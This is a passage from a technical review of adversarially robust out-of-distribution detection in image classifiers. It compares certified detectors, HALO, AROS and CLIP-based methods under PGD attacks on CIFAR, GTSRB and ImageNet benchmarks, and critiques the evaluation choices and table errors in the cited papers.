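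The next table gives mean AUROCs in percent, treating each class in turn as ID and the other nine as OOD. All columns after the first list two-sided guarantees for l2 budgets.

| Dataset | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 78.4 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 22.5 |

A two-sided guarantee at 36/255 is also a guarantee at 72/255 for each one-sided attack. On MNIST, this detector therefore has the same guaranteed AUROC, 78.4%, in both directions. That figure is an average, and the guarantee varies widely between digits. At 72/255, the two-sided guarantee is 96.2% for the digit 0 and 14.1% for the digit 2.

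The symmetry of the guarantee is of little use on CIFAR-10, because the detector barely separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images even when they are unaltered. Its clean AUROC is 57.4%, which is 7.4 points below that of DeepSVDD, a one-class detector without a certificate. On photographs of cats and dogs, its AUROC hardly exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of thing.

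The budgets are also small. An l∞ attack at 2/255 can have an l2 norm of 0.43 on a CIFAR image. A certificate against it would need the ID score to exceed the OOD score by 0.43 if only one of the two inputs is attacked, and by 0.87 if both are.

### Certificates from 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) addresses a related problem. It describes a detector that provably rejects every adversarial example within an l2 budget but also rejects some clean inputs. Rejecting a perturbed ID image counts as correct, and the certificate does not limit the score of an OOD image.

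*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive. Its certificate limits how often such a detector wrongly rejects ID inputs when an attacker controls the outliers. The certificate held throughout a test in which the attacker moved each outlier's features towards the nearest ID example, and the rate of false rejections fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. However, the share of outliers detected dropped from 61.5% to 0.4% when the attacker moved them three quarters of the way. Outliers that close to ID data may be impossible to distinguish from it.

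## From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

HALO is the best-supported two-sided defence on CIFAR-10, but it barely beats chance under attack when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained HALO and the earlier defences on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with the same 40 PGD steps at 8/255. They left out MNIST because its results varied too much between training runs. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and whichever CIFAR set is not ID.

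| ID set | Defence | No attack | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HALO | 90.88 | 76.86 | 77.71 | 58.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 76.12 | 61.52 | 63.40 | 48.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO | 77.62 | 52.27 | 52.30 | 30.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 66.26 | 47.34 | 48.75 | 32.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 68.38 | 45.56 | 47.15 | 27.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 66.85 | 43.19 | 47.18 | 27.71 |
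| CIFAR-100 | OSAD | 62.74 | 45.35 | 44.06 | 28.48 |

HALO's gap on CIFAR-100 is only 0.03 points, but its floor is 52%, so it is not symmetrically robust there. Under the two-sided attack, no defence exceeds 33.86% on any of the five OOD sets.

Without an attack, HALO's AUROC is 13 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which accounts for about half of its decline. The rest comes from less stable scores. A one-sided attack lowers its AUROC by about 25 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 13 or 14 on CIFAR-10.

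Training on outliers also helps much less on CIFAR-100, especially under attack. Adding HALO's outlier terms to TRADES raised AUROC by 17 to 18 points on CIFAR-10, with or without a one-sided attack. On CIFAR-100, the same change added 7.7 points without an attack, but only 2.0 when the attack lowered ID scores and 0.7 when it raised OOD scores. Under the two-sided attack, it reduced AUROC by 3.3 points.

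An attacker without access to HALO's weights does much less damage. Perturbations made to attack ATD left HALO with a two-sided AUROC of 57.81% against CIFAR-10 and 74.89% against SVHN. When the attacks targeted HALO itself, the figures were 24.66% and 34.66%.

### Is the number of classes to blame?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by training HALO on the first 25, 50 or 75 classes of CIFAR-100. These are the averages over the same five OOD sets:

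| Classes | No attack | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.98 | 57.81 | 57.54 | 35.95 |
| 50 | 77.80 | 51.80 | 52.32 | 29.97 |
| 75 | 77.85 | 54.27 | 53.74 | 31.98 |
| 100 | 77.62 | 52.27 | 52.30 | 30.27 |

Going from 25 to 50 classes lowers performance under attack by five or six points, and adding more makes little further difference. Even with 25 classes, HALO is about 20 points below its one-sided results on CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that the number of classes alone doesn't explain the decline, and suggest that the size of the dataset or the variety of its images may matter more.

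But the experiment doesn't fully isolate class count. Each class keeps all its images, so the network trained on 100 classes is also trained on four times as many images as the one trained on 25. Extra classes could make detection harder while extra images make it easier, and the two effects could partly cancel. CIFAR-10 also has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100. Training HALO on a tenth of the images in each CIFAR-10 class would show how much of the decline comes from having fewer images per class.

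Results on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, support the idea that variety matters. GTSRB has 43 classes, yet HALO did far better there than on CIFAR-10, with Textures as the OOD set and a budget of 8/255. Its AUROC was 99.75% without an attack, 98.32% with ID scores lowered, 98.33% with OOD scores raised and 94.25% with both. Signs of the same class look much alike, and none resembles a close-up of fabric or bark. This difference between the signs and Textures also limits the result, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose Textures to stand in for hazards such as fog on the road, which it doesn't show.

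The attack direction that a detector handles worse can also change with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, TRADES does slightly better when the attack raises OOD scores than when it lowers ID scores. On GTSRB, it gets 76.21% when the attack raises OOD scores and 82.74% when it lowers ID scores.

Tiny ImageNet was difficult even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. With the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, HALO averaged 66.34% without an attack, 52.39% and 51.69% under the one-sided attacks, and 38.17% under the two-sided attack. OSAD had a higher two-sided average, 42.56%, and the only two-sided result above chance, 54.28% against SVHN. But it averaged only 56.09% without an attack, so even then it separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images poorly.

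### AROS: artificial outliers and stable features

One defence reports much better results on these datasets. AROS, which Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, introduced, needs no outlier images. They build it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on ID images, then remove its last layer. What remains turns an image into a feature vector.
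2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class. Draw random vectors from it and keep the unlikely ones as artificial outliers.
3. Pass both kinds of vector through a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), a layer that moves its input continuously for a fixed time.
4. Separate the results with a final layer that has two perpendicular weight vectors, one for ID and one for OOD. The probability of the OOD class is the detector's output.

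The parameter β sets the cut-off for "unlikely". In the paper's appendix, β = 0.1 keeps only vectors less likely than 90% of the ID training vectors. Results changed little for values of β up to 0.1.

The ODE is meant to undo the attack's effect on the features. A vector z moves according to

dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small trained network. A point z* with h(z*) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a vector there doesn't move. It is asymptotically stable if vectors that start close enough to it stay close and eventually return. In one dimension, h(z) = −(z − z*) shrinks any deviation by a factor of e⁻⁵, or 0.007, over the time of 5 that AROS uses.

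With many dimensions, stability depends on the matrix of slopes aᵢⱼ, the rate at which component i of h changes with component j of z. Small deviations shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part. This is guaranteed when each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −2) meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.4 and −1.6.

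The stability loss encourages these conditions at the training vectors:

L = CE + γ₁‖h(z)‖ + γ₂ exp(−Σᵢ aᵢᵢ) + γ₃ exp(Σᵢ(−|aᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |aᵢⱼ|))

The cross-entropy term CE separates ID vectors from artificial outliers. The γ₁ term makes the training vectors equilibria, and the γ₃ term makes the diagonal entries dominate their rows. The γ₂ term is meant to make the diagonal entries negative, but its printed sign is wrong, since reducing exp(−Σᵢ aᵢᵢ) makes them larger. Mirzaei and Mathis report that the eigenvalues did become negative in training, so their code probably uses the opposite sign.

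The theory predicts that small enough deviations in the features shrink, but it doesn't specify how small they must be. A change of 8/255 in the pixels may cause a larger deviation than that, so the theory doesn't provide a certificate.

### AROS and HALO compared

Mirzaei and Mathis attack ID and OOD images together, with 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts. They report no one-sided results, so the gap is unknown. But if the attack found the true optimum, neither one-sided AUROC could be lower than the two-sided AUROC. Each cell below gives the AUROC without an attack, then under the two-sided attack at 8/255.

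| ID set | OOD set | HALO, ResNet-18 | AROS, ResNet-18 | AROS, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.44 / 48.85 | 82.2 / 74.4 | 88.2 / 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.59 / 61.92 | 90.5 / 80.7 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 68.17 / 24.05 | 70.7 / 63.7 | 74.3 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.45 / 31.37 | 79.0 / 66.4 | 81.5 / 70.6 |

The budgets are the same, and the larger network accounts for only three to six points of the difference under attack. With a ResNet-18, AROS performs similarly to HALO on unaltered images but 19 to 40 points better under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis's attack is not generally weaker either. For ATD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they report a two-sided AUROC of 37.1%, close to the 34.95% that Lyons Keenan and colleagues found. It is still unclear whether Mirzaei and Mathis's attack works on AROS in particular.

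They describe the attack as fully end-to-end, and their update rule follows the gradient of the complete detector's output. As described, the attack therefore passes through the feature extractor, the ODE and the final layer. But an ODE that shrinks deviations also shrinks gradients. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient weakens the attack only if numerical errors in the ODE solver exceed it. PGD could also miss a damaging perturbation within the budget if the score is flat near each image and changes sharply further away.

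The paper's own ablation, which changes one part of AROS at a time, gives some reason for doubt. The cells again show AUROC without and with the two-sided attack.

| Version | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2 / 80.1 | 74.3 / 67.0 |
| Random noise as artificial outliers | 85.3 / 76.5 | 70.5 / 61.3 |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6 / 67.3 | 66.9 / 57.1 |
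| Feature extractor trained without attacks | 90.1 / 56.7 | 75.2 / 41.8 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the stability loss | 81.4 / 17.6 | 68.4 / 12.7 |

With the same feature extractor, the stability loss adds more than 60 points under attack on CIFAR-10. The 56.7% for an extractor trained without attacks is harder to believe. Switching to such an extractor lowered ATD from 69.3% to 2.9%. If an attacker can give an ID image and an OOD image the same features, no layer that receives only those features can separate them, however stable it is. Extractors trained without attacks usually do little to prevent this when the perturbation limit is 8/255.

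Other tests in the paper give mixed evidence. Adaptive AutoAttack lowered AUROC more than PGD did on eight of nine dataset pairs, by up to 4.8 points, so PGD missed some effective perturbations even with 1,000 steps and ten starts. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at 16/255, PGD reduced AUROC to 70.3%, while three transfer attacks left it at 82.3% to 84.7%. PGD should be the stronger attack if AROS's gradients are informative.

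A more demanding attack would first ignore the ODE and move an ID image's features towards those of an OOD image, or the reverse. The tester would then score the resulting image with the complete detector and run PGD from there. Another check is BPDA, which would keep the ODE in the forward pass but skip it when computing the gradient. Until AROS passes tests like these, its robust AUROCs are weaker evidence of robustness than HALO's, even though HALO's are lower.

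The published tables also contain apparent copying errors. ALOE and ATD have identical results on the LSUN and iSUN scene datasets whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the ID set. A row for AROS with a ResNet-50 matches a row for a different value of β in 17 of 18 numbers.

### Large pre-trained models

Pre-training on large datasets improves detection on unaltered images, but it hasn't made detectors robust. Fort's 2022 attack on a vision transformer cut the AUROC of MSP from 94% to 27% with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

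Detectors built on CLIP, the image-text matching model, have the same weakness. One of them, CATEX, learns text prompts that describe each class and others that describe similar things outside it. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, Mirzaei and Mathis found that CATEX averaged 93.5% on five OOD sets without an attack and 0.5% under their two-sided attack. RODEO, which uses CLIP to help generate outliers for adversarial training, still averaged only 17.3% under attack.

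Adversarial pre-training helped more, but mainly on unaltered images. Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the feature extractor in AROS with a vision transformer adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 74.3% to 85.2% without an attack but fell from 67.0% to 61.0% under attack. The figures under attack depend on the same uncertain attack as the other AROS results.

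### What has been tested on ImageNet

Among the defences compared here, AROS has the only two-sided attack results with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. It averaged 79.8% without an attack and 70.6% with one, while ATOM, ALOE, ATD and RODEO all averaged below 18% under attack.

The perturbation budget for these results is unclear. Mirzaei and Mathis give it as 4/255 in the main text, but a table in their appendix lists the same values at 8/255. In that table, AUROC against LSUN rises from 68.0% at 4/255 to 69.0% at 8/255, so either the attack at 8/255 failed to find perturbations as damaging as those found at 4/255, or the table contains another error.

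Stoica and colleagues name ImageNet in the abstract of the ROSS paper, but they attack only images from the CIFAR sets and report ImageNet results only for unaltered images. Gursoy and Mansard attacked ImageNet images, but to test whether TriScore would reject images that the classifier got wrong. Lorenz and colleagues also attacked the classifier.

The table lists the main attack tests behind the results above. Budgets use the l-infinity norm unless marked otherwise.

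| Study and defence | ID set | Budget | Images attacked | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues, ACET | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | OOD (noise) | PGD on confidence |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, ALOE | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB | 1/255, up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 | Both at once | PGD on the score |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, ATOM | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | OOD | PGD on the score |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, GOOD | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.3, 0.03, 0.01 | OOD | Attack on the score, and proof |
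| Meinke and colleagues, ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 0.01, 8/255 | OOD | Attack on the score, and proof |
| Fort, no defence | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | OOD | Gradient attack on the score |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ATD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Each side, and both | PGD on the score |
| Béthune and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz network | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 to 72/255 (l2) | Both at once | Proof |
| Lorenz and colleagues, 16 post-hoc detectors | CIFAR, ImageNet-1K | 8/255, 4/255 | ID | Classifier-level |
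| Mirzaei and Mathis, AROS | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | 8/255; 4/255 or 8/255 on ImageNet | Both at once | PGD on the score, 1,000 steps |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255; 2/255 on Tiny ImageNet | Each side, and both | PGD on output entropy, 40 steps |
| Li and colleagues, SaGD | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Both at once | Classifier-level |
| Stoica and colleagues, ROSS | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 to 8/255 | Each side | PGD on the base score, without noise |
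| Gursoy and Mansard, TriScore | ImageNet-1K | 4/255 | ID | Classifier-level, and adaptive |
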